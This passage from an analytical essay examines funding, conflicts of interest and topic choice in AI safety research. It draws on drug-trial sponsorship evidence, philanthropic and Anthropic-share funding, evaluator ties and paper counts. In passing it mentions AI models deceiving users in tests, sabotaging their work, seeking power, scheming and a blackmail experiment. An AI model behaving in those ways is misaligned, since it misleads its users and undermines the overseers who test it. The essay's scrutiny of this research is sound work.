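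Kaplan and Irvin say they can't prove registration caused the drop, and ordinary care for heart patients had also improved, making it harder for a new treatment to add anything. But in 12 of the 25 later trials, the treatment had a significant benefit on some measure other than the declared one. If investigators had been free to pick their main outcome afterwards, they could have announced success about as often as their predecessors did. The trials were publicly funded, so the temptation to find a benefit can't have come only from a company's money. And 23 of the later 25 had some industry support, often free medicines, yet nearly all found no benefit on the declared outcome.

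Other evidence on registration is mixed but mostly encouraging. *Adherence to the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors' (ICMJE) prospective registration* found favourable results in 64 percent of registered trials and 89 percent of unregistered ones, although only 35 trials were unregistered. Decker and Ottaviani (2023), in *Preregistration and Credibility of Clinical Trials*, found that among unregistered drug trials the number of results jumps just past the threshold for statistical significance, as one would expect if people were adjusting or withholding results that fell just short. The sponsorship effect Oostrom found also shrank after leading journals began to require registration in 2005. However, *Association of trial registration with the results and conclusions of published trials* found that registered trials of new cancer drugs were as likely as unregistered ones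 to favour the drug being tested.

Disclosure takes less effort than registration and is much more common, but it has a weaker record. *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) reports experiments in which advisers helped other people make an estimate and earned more if it was wrong in a particular direction. Advisers who had to disclose this incentive gave more biased advice. Some felt that the warning gave them moral permission to exaggerate, and some exaggerated to offset the discount they expected. Recipients discounted the advice, but too little, so disclosure could leave them worse off than if they had not been told.

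Later experiments found that disclosure helps when advisers can choose whether to have a conflict of interest. *No Conflict*, from the Association for Psychological Science, describes a task by Sunita Sah and George Loewenstein in which advisers helped people estimate how many dots in a grid of 900 were filled. The advisers knew the answer was 409, while the people they advised saw only a small part of the grid. The advisers could earn more if the estimate was wrong. When Sah and Loewenstein let advisers choose how to be paid, those who would have to disclose a conflict tended to avoid having one. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, add that disclosure looks most effective in experiments that make it unrealistically obvious that the adviser is lying on purpose. It should do less against motivated reasoning.

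An AI company has an unavoidable conflict of interest when it writes about its own model, and its name on the cover of the system card discloses that conflict. The experiments suggest that readers probably don't allow for it enough, even if they feel they have.

### Technology companies and academic AI research

In AI, researchers have counted financial ties more often than they have compared the findings of sponsored and unsponsored studies. For the best-known count, *The Grey Hoodie Project*, Abdalla and Abdalla (2020) searched the websites and CVs of 267 computer science professors at MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Toronto for funding from any of 14 technology companies, including Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Of the 149 professors whose funding they could establish, 77 (52 percent) had received a grant or award from one of the companies.

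Among professors who had published on the ethics of AI, the figure was 19 of 33, or 58 percent. When Abdalla and Abdalla also counted student fellowships and any past employment, including internships, it rose to 32 of 33, or 97 percent. The 97 percent figure has been widely cited. *Smokescreen* (Hiscott, 2025) gives it as the share of ethics faculty with such ties but doesn't mention the 16 other professors whose history Abdalla and Abdalla could not establish. With those included, the true share is between 65 and 98 percent.

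Even 65 percent is a lot, but the same data offer little support for the claim that companies single out ethicists, because 58 percent of all AI professors with known funding had also won company grants or awards. Abdalla and Abdalla say they don't mean to question any individual's integrity. Their most direct evidence of influence on content comes from leaked documents in which Google told its own employees to "strike a positive tone" in their research.

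In *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025), Gnewuch, Ruas and two colleagues studied a much larger sample of 49,811 papers from ten leading AI conferences between 2018 and 2022. They identified funders from the papers' acknowledgements, so they missed any support that was not acknowledged. About 10 percent of the papers had industry funding. Those papers had a median of 86 citations, compared with 44 for papers with other funders and 10 for papers that named no funder.

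Some of their other claims are weaker than they look. The abstract says that 12 percent of industry-funded papers were highly cited, against 4 percent of those with other funders and 2 percent of those with none. These percentages are each group's h-index (the largest number h such that h papers have at least h citations each) divided by its number of papers. An h-index normally grows more slowly than the number of papers, so this calculation favours the industry-funded group, which is the smallest. The paper's title also describes industry-funded research as more insular. Industry-funded papers do cite one another slightly more than average, but this tendency is stronger among papers with public funding and among those with no funding.

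Citations measure attention, which matters if newcomers copy successful researchers, as in Holman and Bruner's simulation. But measuring a funding effect would require comparing the papers' conclusions, which neither Abdalla and Abdalla nor Gnewuch and Ruas did. To measure one in AI safety, someone would have to do what Oostrom did with pairs of drugs and collect tests of the same model for the same danger by teams with different funders, including unpublished tests.

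### How far the drug and tobacco analogies reach

A sound AI study can favour its sponsor in much the same ways as a medical one. A company can run many internal tests and describe only some of them in a system card. It can compare a new model with its predecessor, which makes the added danger look small, or with no AI at all, which makes it look large. It can also write a summary that is more reassuring than the results. A reader who knows the medical evidence would therefore ask about missing tests before looking for mistakes in the published ones.

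The size of the effect doesn't carry over to AI research. Cochrane's ratio of 1.27 is an average over thousands of trials in which the sponsor clearly wanted to find that its product worked. Suppose that a test catches a new AI model deceiving its users. The result helps a philanthropist who funds AI safety justify years of grants. The company that built the model may have to delay its release, although candour could also earn it some trust from regulators. A rival company gains a selling point, unless the result leads to rules that bind the rival too. To calculate a similar ratio for AI, researchers would have to decide which results favour which funder before seeing the results, because afterwards they could find a motive for nearly any of them.

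A gap between studies is also harder to interpret when their funders have opposed interests. Oostrom found a sponsorship effect of 39 percent when comparing company trials with trials in which no manufacturer had a stake, and 83 percent among industry-funded trials whose sponsors had conflicting interests. The second figure is plausibly larger because it combines two biases that pull in opposite directions. Similarly, if tests funded by an AI company found deception in 2 percent of runs and tests funded by a worried philanthropist found it in 20 percent, the gap would be a reason to suspect that funding mattered, but it wouldn't show which number was closer to the truth.

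Researchers without company money may also be biased. *Nonindustry-Sponsored Preclinical Studies on Statins Yield Greater Efficacy Estimates Than Industry-Sponsored Studies* is a review of animal experiments in which the studies without industry money found larger benefits. The industry-funded studies still drew favourable conclusions more often, in 18 of 19 cases compared with 21 of 28. One possible explanation for the larger benefits in the unsponsored studies is that a company deciding whether to pay for human trials needs to know early if a drug will fail, while an academic needs something to publish. An AI company has a similar reason to want accurate tests for its own use, since a model that sabotages its work would be expensive. This is a reason to trust the company's internal findings somewhat more than its public statements.

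The tobacco analogy has further problems. Tobacco companies publicly denied dangers they acknowledged in private, which outsiders know because lawsuits forced the companies to release millions of internal documents. Leaders of AI companies, by contrast, often announce the danger themselves. Hiscott concedes that this limits the analogy, but suggests, cynically, that they may overstate the risk to make themselves indispensable to regulators. With that addition, the analogy fits whether companies keep quiet about the danger or warn of it, so neither behavior is evidence for it. Abdalla and Abdalla acknowledge that they chose tobacco partly for the "negative gut reaction" it provokes. They also point out that technology companies make the same argument about funding when it suits them. Google, for example, dismissed a campaign group's critical work on the ground that Google's rival Oracle was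 paying for it.

Bero expects every interest group to interpret evidence in its own favour, including public health groups, which tend to emphasise harm because they want regulation. Public health groups had a policy to promote on passive smoking, but they were also right that it causes disease. A reader in the 1980s who discounted both sides equally would have ended up about halfway between the truth and the tobacco industry's position.

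## Records of money, careers and community

Records of AI safety funding are patchier than those for drug trials. They consist of grant databases, donor pages, a stock market filing and people's employment histories, and mostly show who has ties to whom. They can still settle some factual disputes, such as whether an evaluator takes a company's money and whether fear of AI came before the grants.

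### Philanthropic funders

The *AI safety funder bulletin*, a digest from mid-2026, lists eleven philanthropic funders. Its figures are often best guesses from public information. Coefficient Giving is by far the largest funder. Most of its money comes from Good Ventures, a foundation that Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, started in 2011.

| Funder | Given to AI safety in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
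|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400 million | $1 billion |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $350 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $30 million |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million |
| OpenAI Foundation | none | $250 million |
| The other six together | about $30 million | about $50 million |

By these figures, Coefficient Giving provided nearly three-quarters of the total in 2025. Its share is expected to fall to about 56 percent in 2026, even as its spending more than doubles. The 2025 share could be too low, because it counts only Coefficient's published AI safety grants. Some money may also be counted twice, since these funders give to one another. The table leaves out governments and the AI companies' own safety teams.

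In *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025), Coefficient Giving says that it and Good Ventures provide "a concentrated share" of philanthropic funding for AI safety, and it asks other donors to correct its blind spots. It admits that it was slow to recognise that better AI models were making technical safety research more worthwhile. It also estimates that philanthropists spent $9 billion to $15 billion on climate change in 2023, about 20 times what they spent on AI safety in 2024, which implies $450 million to $750 million for AI safety.

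More funders won't necessarily make the field more independent of AI companies. The OpenAI Foundation made no AI safety grants in 2025, but it would be the third-largest funder in 2026 if it gave the expected $250 million. It owns a large stake in OpenAI, and one of OpenAI's co-founders runs its work on AI resilience.

### Anthropic's shares

Some of the money for AI safety may also depend on Anthropic's share price. Moskovitz invested in the company early and attended its board meetings as a nonvoting observer. Bass claims in the post that Good Ventures holds more than $7.7 billion of Anthropic stock, up from $500 million about 16 months earlier, and that METR depends on it financially. These figures need checking because they have circulated widely.

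The New York Times confirmed part of the story on 19 November 2026, in an article that Jacobine (2026) excerpts in *One of Anthropic’s Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy*. Moskovitz and Tuna moved their Anthropic stake into a nonprofit in early 2025 so that they would not profit personally from selling it, and the stake is now worth billions. Their spokesman declined to name the nonprofit. The article doesn't confirm that Good Ventures holds the stake or that the stake is worth $7.7 billion, so both claims should be treated as unverified. If the holder is a private foundation, its annual tax return should eventually confirm or refute them.

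Moskovitz told the Times that AI is "moving too fast" and that Anthropic and its rivals should slow down, which doesn't fit the theory that investors play down the danger. Even so, the nonprofit he runs with his wife will have more to give away if Anthropic does well.

Anthropic's founders have the same conflict on a larger scale. All seven have pledged to give most of their fortunes to charity. Sataua (2026), in *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*, quotes the pledge from the company's stock market filing as "80% of their personal equity in Anthropic", which is narrower than the common description of 80 percent of their wealth. Estimates of the pledge's value have risen with the company's, from $37.8 billion in March 2026, in Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?*, to $79.4 billion in October, in Sataua.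 At the price of $83 a share that Anthropic set in November, the pledge was worth $112 billion.

As Canelakes (2026) reports in *'Voluntary, revocable'*, the filing describes the pledges as not legally binding, and the founders have not decided when they will give, how much, or to whom. They can't sell some of their shares for up to a year. The pledges are therefore weak evidence of influence on research that has already appeared, although people hoping for a grant may be as careful not to offend the donor as those who already have one.

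The pledge reduces the founders' personal gain from a high share price, but it gives them a charitable reason to want one. Someone who expects the shares to pay for malaria nets or safety research could sincerely believe that a faster release would save lives. The founders could also keep control of the company. According to Sataua, they will together hold 50.1 percent of the votes on most shareholder matters, and each could give away 98 percent of their shares and still have a say in how the group votes.

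Employees' donations could reach the field sooner. About half of Anthropic's staff pledge shares through a scheme in which the company adds more. Canelakes cites an estimate that employees have pledged about $23 billion and that the company would add about $53 billion, at $95 a share. If 1 percent of that $76 billion went to AI safety, the field would receive $760 million, more than all eleven funders in the table together gave in 2025. But many employees can't sell or donate most of their shares until spring 2027, and they may prefer other causes.

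Anthropic has put 5 percent of its shares into a fund for public benefit. Its *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) rules out using those shares for lobbying or political giving. The company also gave $40 million in 2026 to Public First Action, a group that campaigns for AI safeguards and backs candidates who support them. This donation is more relevant to the charge of regulatory capture than the charitable pledges are, because it is company money spent on getting AI regulated, but it doesn't show that regulation would hurt Anthropic's rivals more than Anthropic.

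### What METR and Epoch AI receive

METR and Epoch AI are two of the nonprofits whose work people cite most often in arguments about AI progress. METR refuses company money, while Epoch AI accepts it for some projects and publishes a list of its clients.

METR says it has never accepted funding from AI companies. It also can't accept donations "made by or at the direction of" employees of companies that build the most advanced models. The phrase "at the direction of" matters because wealthy people often give through a donor-advised fund, an account that a charity legally owns but whose grants the donor recommends. METR's supporters include the Audacious Project (a funding initiative housed at TED), Schmidt Sciences, the Pew Charitable Trusts, the UK government's AI Security Institute and pooled funds such as Longview Philanthropy's. A small part of its income comes from a contract with the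 European AI Office.

METR accepts free use of AI models from companies it assesses. Companies normally charge for this use by the token, a unit of text a little shorter than a word, and METR describes the free tokens it receives as "significant". It uses them for research and engineering as well as for evaluations. Although the tokens are not money, METR relies on the companies for something valuable that they could stop providing. This reliance does not show whether METR's findings favour those companies.

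METR now refuses donations from all employees of AI companies, but its rule used to be looser. In an earlier fundraising post, it was open to donations from individual employees as long as they weren't senior decision-makers and the money made up less than half of its funding. By March 2026, it told Transformer, it was refusing money from company executives and from anyone it worked with directly on major decisions about risk, though in practice it had generally been stricter than that.

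This makes Bass's claim that METR is "on Anthropic's payroll" false in any ordinary sense. The weaker claim, that METR depends on Moskovitz's money, is harder to check. Neither Coefficient Giving nor Good Ventures is on METR's list of supporters, but the list is incomplete, omits amounts and includes pooled funds without their donors' names. A commenter on *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a 2026 recruitment post by Coefficient's staff, says that Coefficient has funded "almost all" of five nonprofits, one of which is METR, but doesn't say which it hasn't funded. Some of Moskovitz's money may therefore have reached METR, but these records don't show that METR depends on it.

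Epoch AI, which tracks trends in AI, publishes the dates and amounts of nearly all the large donations it receives. Its *Funders* page lists $22,732,096 from Coefficient Giving in October 2026 alone. Coefficient's donations since June 2022 total $47.8 million, about 96 percent of all donations with a listed amount. Coefficient's share of Epoch AI's total income is lower, because the page omits donations below $70,000 and the amounts clients paid.

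Epoch AI's clients include OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Anthropic. For example, it developed the mathematics test FrontierMath for OpenAI and evaluated models for Google DeepMind and xAI. It also invests some of its funds in a diversified portfolio that includes AI and semiconductor stocks. Its ties give it reasons to please both AI companies and a philanthropist who worries about AI. It says it looks for full editorial independence when choosing partners, and that its staff disagree about whether advancing AI will be good for the world.

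Epoch AI has more ties to companies than METR does, but readers can work out what share of its donations comes from one philanthropic funder, which they can't do for METR. Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, reports that a third evaluator, Redwood Research, received $36 million from the same funder, Coefficient Giving, in November 2025. OpenAI later asked Redwood to help analyse the break-in at Hugging Face. Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, told Smith that this kind of safety infrastructure "clearly would not exist without philanthropic support". He sees that as a good reason to fund it, since governments are slow and companies should not regulate themselves.

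### Moves between funders, evaluators and companies

People also move between these organisations. Holden Karnofsky co-founded Open Philanthropy, now works at Anthropic, and led the development of the safety policy that Anthropic published in February 2026. He is married to Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president. Carlsmith, whose account of Open Philanthropy's early thinking appears above, also went from Open Philanthropy to Anthropic. Not every move is about AI risk. The OpenAI Foundation, for example, hired Jacob Trefethen from Coefficient to lead its work on treating and preventing disease.

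Training programmes supply staff to all of these employers. Coefficient Giving has funded ML Alignment and Theory Scholars (MATS), which matches early-career researchers with mentors. Coefficient says MATS reports that 80 percent of its alumni go on to work in AI safety and security, some of them at AI companies. Social ties add to professional ones. Nearly 30 Anthropic employees registered for an effective altruism conference in San Francisco in February 2026, more than twice as many as from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta's superintelligence lab combined. Coefficient acknowledges in the public summary of its *Conflict of Interest Policy* that many of its staff have close personal ties to organisations that benefit from its grants.

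Joe Bak-Coleman's *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (2026) is the most ambitious attempt to put these ties together. Its subject is the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organisations that includes METR. The forum had published an open letter on embedded evaluators, who are outsiders working within a company with access like that of its employees. In it, the forum said that companies should rely on evaluators who are "meaningfully independent". Bak-Coleman asks whether the forum's own members meet that standard.

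Bak-Coleman drew an interactive map of connections among AI companies, charities linked to effective altruism, and evaluators, with a link to the source for each connection. A second, simpler version groups everyone into billionaires, companies, charities and evaluators. He says that the map is not exhaustive and that he used AI extensively to make it, and he asks readers to report errors. He describes a pattern in which billionaires invest in AI companies and fund charities, the charities set up evaluators, and staff move freely among the companies, charities and evaluators.

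One of his examples is Page Hedley, who runs the evaluator Guidelight. Hedley has advised OpenAI on policy and ethics, held a fellowship at a Georgetown University centre that received effective altruist funding, directed the AI programme at Longview Philanthropy and co-founded a forecasting institute. Another is Rajiv Dattani, a METR board member and former chief operating officer, who was also a founding adviser to the evaluator Transluce.

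The usual reply is that a tie to a company doesn't show that the company had any influence. Hedley's career is compatible with loyalty to OpenAI, disappointment in it, or neither. The map also can't show whether evaluators are more closely connected to companies than chance would predict, because expertise in advanced AI is scarce and much of it is inside the companies. Suppose a fifth of all qualified people have worked for an AI company, and twelve evaluators each hire ten qualified people at random. Each evaluator would have an 89 percent chance of hiring at least one former company employee, so a map would link about eleven of the twelve to industry even though none had sought such people out.

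Maps of ties between organisations tend to make unequal ties look equal. A $36 million grant and a past advisory role may each appear as one line, although the grant pays salaries and the adviser may have attended only a few meetings. Grouping the organisations into four categories makes this worse, because it hides which evaluator has which tie. For example, METR refuses donations from company employees but is put in the same category as any evaluator that accepts them.

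Bak-Coleman anticipates part of this reply, that the billionaires have moved their shares into charities and former employees have sold theirs. He answers that the problem is the structure and how the public sees it. He borrows a test from METR's own conflict of interest policy, which is whether a reasonable outsider who knew the full details would trust an assessment materially less. He asks how readers would feel if the companies were BP and Shell and the charity were called "Carboniferous Giving".

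The point about ties and effects doesn't refute this argument, because Bak-Coleman doesn't need to show that any assessment was wrong. Companies use outside evaluators partly so that people will believe the companies, and even an honest evaluator can't help with that if nobody trusts it. But public trust also depends on what people know about the alternatives. A reader who distrusts METR because of its donors still has to decide whether to trust the company's own staff more.

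### A shared culture and where it came from

Employment records can't show why so many of these people agree. In *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, Campos and Schiff trace the agreement to two small organisations. Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the first, now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), in 2000 to speed up the development of human-level AI. In 2005 it began working on the dangers instead, after its staff realised that such a system might kill everyone. The second was Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, whose founder, Nick Bostrom, discussed these ideas with MIRI's members on mailing lists for more than a decade before writing the book *Superintelligence*.

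These dates support the defenders' claim that the concern came before the large grants. MIRI changed its mission when it was funded by modest gifts from a few private donors, and Coefficient's staff say their own AI grants began in 2015. For MIRI at least, large grants can't have caused the original concern, though they could still explain why people who shared it later came to dominate the field.

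The same history shows that some of the same people funded both AI safety and AI development almost from the start. Yudkowsky introduced the founders of DeepMind to Peter Thiel, then MIRI's main donor, and Thiel became DeepMind's first investor. Moskovitz later donated to OpenAI and invested in Anthropic, hoping for safer AI in both cases. Critics who find this overlap suspicious are right that it exists, but the investors could have acted out of concern, ambition or both.

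Much of the community's thinking developed on LessWrong, a shared blog built around a set of essays by Yudkowsky. According to Campos and Schiff, its members value openness to inconvenient truths and prefer to settle questions by explicit calculation. They also developed a common vocabulary, such as "alignment" (making an AI system's goals match human values) and "corrigibility" (a system's willingness to let people correct it). Researchers and government bodies now use some of these terms. A newcomer who learns the vocabulary also learns which problems the community considers important, so people can come to agree without anyone paying or pressuring them.

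Critics whom Campos and Schiff quote call the result a "near-monoculture". It could persist partly because of a lack of feedback. A charity that distributes malaria nets can count cases of malaria, but some of the disasters AI safety researchers fear could only happen in the future, so an approach that doesn't work may never visibly fail. Campos and Schiff also report a criticism that only a minority of members of MIRI and the Oxford institute had a background in technical AI research, which might mean their concepts don't fit real systems well.

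A community's history can show how ideas spread but can't measure how much the culture changed anyone's conclusions. People who leave the community, or never join because they disagree, also appear less often in its archives than people who stay and write. Shared beliefs can come from shared evidence rather than bias, as many do among virologists. Telling whether evidence or bias explains the agreement would require knowing what similarly informed people outside the community believe.

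### Disputes over grants

Some of the sharpest criticism of the funders comes from people who depend on them or work alongside them. Transformer reports that Holly Elmore, executive director of PauseAI US, which campaigns for a halt to AI development, has accused Coefficient of refusing to fund her group "because they serve Anthropic's interests". Elmore has an obvious interest, and funders reject most applicants, for many reasons. Transformer also has an interest, since Coefficient is its main funder. It disclosed this in an article that often criticised Coefficient's position, so at least one grantee has scrutinised its funder in public.

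Critics within the movement also complain more broadly that its grantmakers are insiders who mostly learned their trade there, seldom have experience at conventional foundations, and often judge proposals without a published scoring system. If so, grantmakers could easily favour familiar people and ideas without noticing. In response to similar complaints, Coefficient's staff have said that they fund many people who disagree with them, including some who doubt that AI poses a catastrophic risk, and that several of their grantees regularly criticise AI companies.

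The shortage of grantmakers makes each one's outlook more important. In *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, Coefficient estimates that a new recruit would probably direct more than $30 million in the first year and could direct more than $100 million. According to the post, Coefficient's staff also increasingly identify a gap in the field, look for someone to found an organisation to fill it, and help set it up, instead of waiting for applications. Their examples include additional specialised outside auditors and a scorecard for AI companies.

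This gives some support to Bak-Coleman's description of charities setting up evaluators. The selection effect in the earlier example came from a donor choosing among researchers who already held their views. When a funder instead decides what an organisation should do and then finds its founder, the funder's outlook influences the question being studied as well as the choice of people. The organisation may still do excellent work, and may criticise its funder. But counting how many independent groups have reached the same conclusion would be misleading if one funder had started several of them to work on the problems it considered most urgent.

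Readers challenged the post in the comments. One, who has worked as a temporary grantmaker for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, asked why Coefficient needed more staff when five established nonprofits, including METR and Apollo Research, could each put another $10 million to use. The commenter argued that if quick decisions by temporary staff work well, Coefficient could make them too, and if they don't, the Survival and Flourishing Fund should stop making them. Coefficient replied that some groups want less of their money to come from a single source, some are waiting for a review, and others could use more money but not as well as competing projects could.

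Another commenter pointed out that the young recruits Coefficient had cited as proof of its openness all went to Harvard or Oxford. A third thought Coefficient's early grant to OpenAI looked "fairly terrible with the benefit of hindsight" and wanted the funder to reflect publicly on what had gone wrong. The views of people who happened to comment don't show how common such complaints are. Still, insiders are arguing openly with the field's largest funder, which is some evidence against the strongest claims of conformity, though people who need its money may be more cautious.

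The clearest evidence of selection comes from Coefficient Giving. In 2025 it wrote that it sometimes finds outstanding projects that Good Ventures chooses not to support, such as some conservative groups working on AI policy. Coefficient tries to find other donors for them. But because Good Ventures provides so much of the money, its preferences can affect which political arguments for AI safety the public hears most, even if every group it funds is sincere.

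Money from Anthropic's employees could strengthen a different preference, for measures that help companies reduce risk without slowing them down. Karnofsky has argued for such measures. Critics see this as motivated reasoning by someone whose employer would lose from a slowdown, but it could also be a practical judgement about what companies will agree to. Transformer expects evaluation and technical research to attract more of the employees' donations than campaigns for a pause, and quotes a forum user who predicts that donors from the industry will be reluctant to "bite the hand that feeds them". If grants follow that pattern, the donors' records will show it over the next few years.

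### Money on the other side

Opponents of AI safety also have financial ties. David Sacks is a venture capitalist, and Smith notes that Coefficient's critics include people in the AI industry who think safety fears are overstated. Rules that slow AI development could cost companies and their investors a lot of money, so people who own AI shares have a direct reason to hope the fears are unfounded. Some advocacy groups also favour the industry. Transformer cites the Abundance Institute as an example of those pushing for lighter regulation or unrestrained AI development.

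Bass and Wang traced the ties of people who warn about AI, and their method would work just as well on people who dismiss the warnings. An investigator could start with investors in AI companies, list the think tanks and campaigns those investors fund, and track the staff who move between those groups, the companies and the government. The resulting map would have the same limits as Bak-Coleman's.

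Critics who examine only one side's financial interests are treating money as a reason for doubt only when they dislike the conclusion. If an indirect and unverified link to Anthropic's shares is enough to dismiss METR's findings, then owning AI shares outright is a stronger reason to dismiss an investor who calls the danger a hoax. If the investor's claim should instead be judged on the evidence, so should METR's findings.

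## Counts of what researchers study and what companies test

If funding and outlook distort AI safety research, the distortion should be visible in the topics researchers study. Several teams have looked for it by sorting research papers by topic, and others have checked which dangers AI companies' documents cover. Many of these counts compare AI safety with AI ethics, the field that studies discrimination, loss of privacy and other harms that AI systems already cause.

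### Who works with whom

In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) measured how often safety and ethics researchers write papers together. They searched 102,329 papers from 12 conferences held between 2020 and 2025 for 114 safety terms, such as "reward hacking", and 102 ethics terms, such as "algorithmic bias". Many of the results were irrelevant, so they used a language model to screen each title and abstract and remove papers mainly about other topics, which left 6,442 papers. In a check of 120 decisions, the model agreed with each of two human readers more than 90 percent of the time.

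A paper counted as pure safety if all its matching terms came from the safety list, and as pure ethics if they all came from the ethics list. About 45 percent of the papers fell into each group, and the remaining 9.5 percent matched terms from both lists. To study collaboration, Roytburg and Miller kept the 4,564 authors who had written at least two of the papers.

They found that 83.1 percent of collaborations were between people in the same field. Their figures imply about 2.8 collaborations within safety and 2.1 within ethics for every one between the two fields. If researchers had chosen co-authors without regard to field, about half of all collaborations would have been between the two fields, rather than 16.9 percent.

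The other evidence of a split is weaker. Roytburg and Miller call the links between the fields fragile because 58.0 percent of the shortest co-author chains between safety and ethics researchers pass through just 1 percent of authors. But the figure was still 52.9 percent when they shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, so most of this concentration is unrelated to the division between the fields. They also found that 16.9 percent of safety–ethics pairs were within five steps of each other, compared with 21.5 percent under random labels. But the share was slightly lower still for pairs of ethics researchers, at 15.0 percent.

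About half of the 4,564 authors also had terms from both lists in their work. Some of this overlap is only shared vocabulary, since "transparency" is on one list and "AI transparency" is on the other.

Most scientists write with colleagues who share their methods, so some separation between fields is normal. This separation could leave each field's assumptions unchallenged. But co-authorship data can't distinguish a split caused by funding or outlook from one caused by training.

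### What safety papers are about

Silva examined 69,290 papers from ten conferences, most of them the same ones as above, and a language model again sorted the papers by topic. The number of safety papers grew from 34 in 2020, or 0.5 percent of that year's papers, to 1,282 in 2025, or 6.4 percent. Ethics had slightly fewer, at 1,213.

As Silva expected, safety papers said little about harm to particular groups. Only 11 percent of them mentioned any harm to people or social groups, compared with 78 percent of ethics papers. Of 2,182 safety papers, 8 mentioned race.

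Some of this follows from the definitions. Silva told the model to file studies of social bias under ethics unless they treated it mainly as a safety problem, and acknowledges that this was a design choice. But Silva also looked at the authors' own wording, regardless of the field the model had assigned. Several papers showed that filters for toxic language, which are a safety measure, harm speakers of African American English, yet their authors presented even these findings as ethics.

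Two of Silva's results fit poorly with the idea that fear of extinction has taken over the research agenda. The first is that ethics research grew along with safety research. The number of ethics papers nearly quadrupled between 2020 and 2025, and their share of all papers stayed between 5 and 7 percent, although at the main machine learning and language conferences it fell to 4.2 percent.

Second, few papers dealt with the catastrophes that critics say preoccupy the field. Of the safety papers, 28, or 1.3 percent, were about scheming, dangerous capabilities, biological risk or ways to control an untrustworthy model. Another 72 percent were about interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) or training models to behave as intended. Researchers might choose these topics because they fear a catastrophe or because they want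 a more reliable chatbot. The share of work on catastrophic risk in the whole field is probably higher than 1.3 percent, because much of it appears in company reports and online papers that never go to a conference.

An older count, *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024), sorts 80 papers published by Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI from January 2022 to July 2024.

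| Topic | Papers |
|---|---|
| Better use of human feedback in training | 31 |
| Interpretability | 19 |
| Robustness to unusual inputs | 10 |
| Tests for dangerous capabilities | 9 |
| Tendencies to seek power | 3 |
| Honesty | 3 |
| Systems designed to be safe from the start | 2 |
| Making models forget dangerous knowledge | 2 |
| Deliberately built examples of misbehaving models | 1 |
| Interactions between several AI systems | 0 |
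| Control of models that may be untrustworthy | 0 |

The table is now dated and predates the blackmail experiment that critics of scheming research often cite, but Delaney and colleagues' explanation of companies' choices is still useful. They considered three incentives: a good reputation, compliance with regulation, and more useful products. Training on human feedback began as a safety technique, but it also makes a chatbot more helpful, which may be why it comes first in the table. Delaney and colleagues expected companies to gain little from studying interactions between AI systems, designing systems to be safe from the start, or building misbehaving models on purpose, and suggested that these topics might progress slowly without outside funding.

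Delaney and colleagues left the values of companies' staff out of their analysis. The founders of all three companies had cited large-scale risks from AI as a motive, but the researchers could not tell which topics that motive would favour. Their analysis therefore can't separate the effect of outlook from that of money. It also can't show whether companies neglected present harms, because it covers only work on large-scale risks.

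In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) compared research from five AI companies and six American universities. They searched 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025 for terms related to risky uses and everyday harms, including medicine, misinformation and addictive design. These terms appeared in 4 percent of company papers and 6 percent of university papers. Strauss and colleagues blame both commercial incentives and an ideology centred on existential risk.

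A gap of two percentage points is weak evidence against company money, since university researchers mostly studied other things too. The differences between topics are more informative. As a share of their total output, companies published about a third as much as universities on misinformation, but about twice as much on hallucinations and other factual errors. Both are present harms, so a preoccupation with extinction doesn't explain the difference. A commercial explanation fits better, because customers will pay for a model that makes fewer mistakes. However, companies published only about 8 papers on misinformation and 24 on errors.

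### Why so few studies involve people

According to Silva, 1.1 percent of safety papers studied people, compared with 10.5 percent of ethics papers. This affects which harms the field can detect. A team can automatically test whether a model gives dangerous instructions, but it has to study people to learn whether they become dependent on a chatbot.

In *Studying People to Study AI*, Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026) surveyed 93 safety and ethics researchers about studies of people and interviewed 17. Respondents rated how much several barriers to doing such studies had affected them, from 0 to 4. Lack of time scored 2.6, lack of funding 2.3 and lack of participants 1.8. A preference for not doing such research scored 1.3, and doubts about its usefulness 1.2. Researchers in technical, social and policy work all valued studies of people more than they carried them out.

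Studies of people can cost far more than computational ones. After losing a major grant, one interviewee could not go ahead with a $300,000 study of how people's brains respond to AI. Another estimated that a computational paper costs less than $1,000.

Training and status also influence what researchers study. Technical researchers valued studies of people less than social researchers did, and worked less often with other disciplines. One said that her advisers were theorists and that she avoided studies of people because colleagues would take them as a sign that she was there only because she was a woman.

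Different fears don't seem to explain why technical and social researchers use different methods. Bo and colleagues asked respondents to rate four scenarios, including the erosion of human skills and human extinction, and respondents from different disciplines largely agreed on how serious each one was.

The sample probably makes researchers look more favourable to human studies than they are. Most respondents came through a conference meant to bring safety and ethics together, and those who agreed to an interview were likely already interested in human studies. Respondents may also find it easier to admit to a lack of money than a lack of interest.

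### What company documents cover

In their safety frameworks, AI companies set out which dangers they promise to watch for. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 of these frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34 percent, followed by OpenAI at 33 percent. The median was 18 percent, and Cohere scored lowest, at 8 percent. A company that copied the best existing provision for every criterion would score 51 percent.

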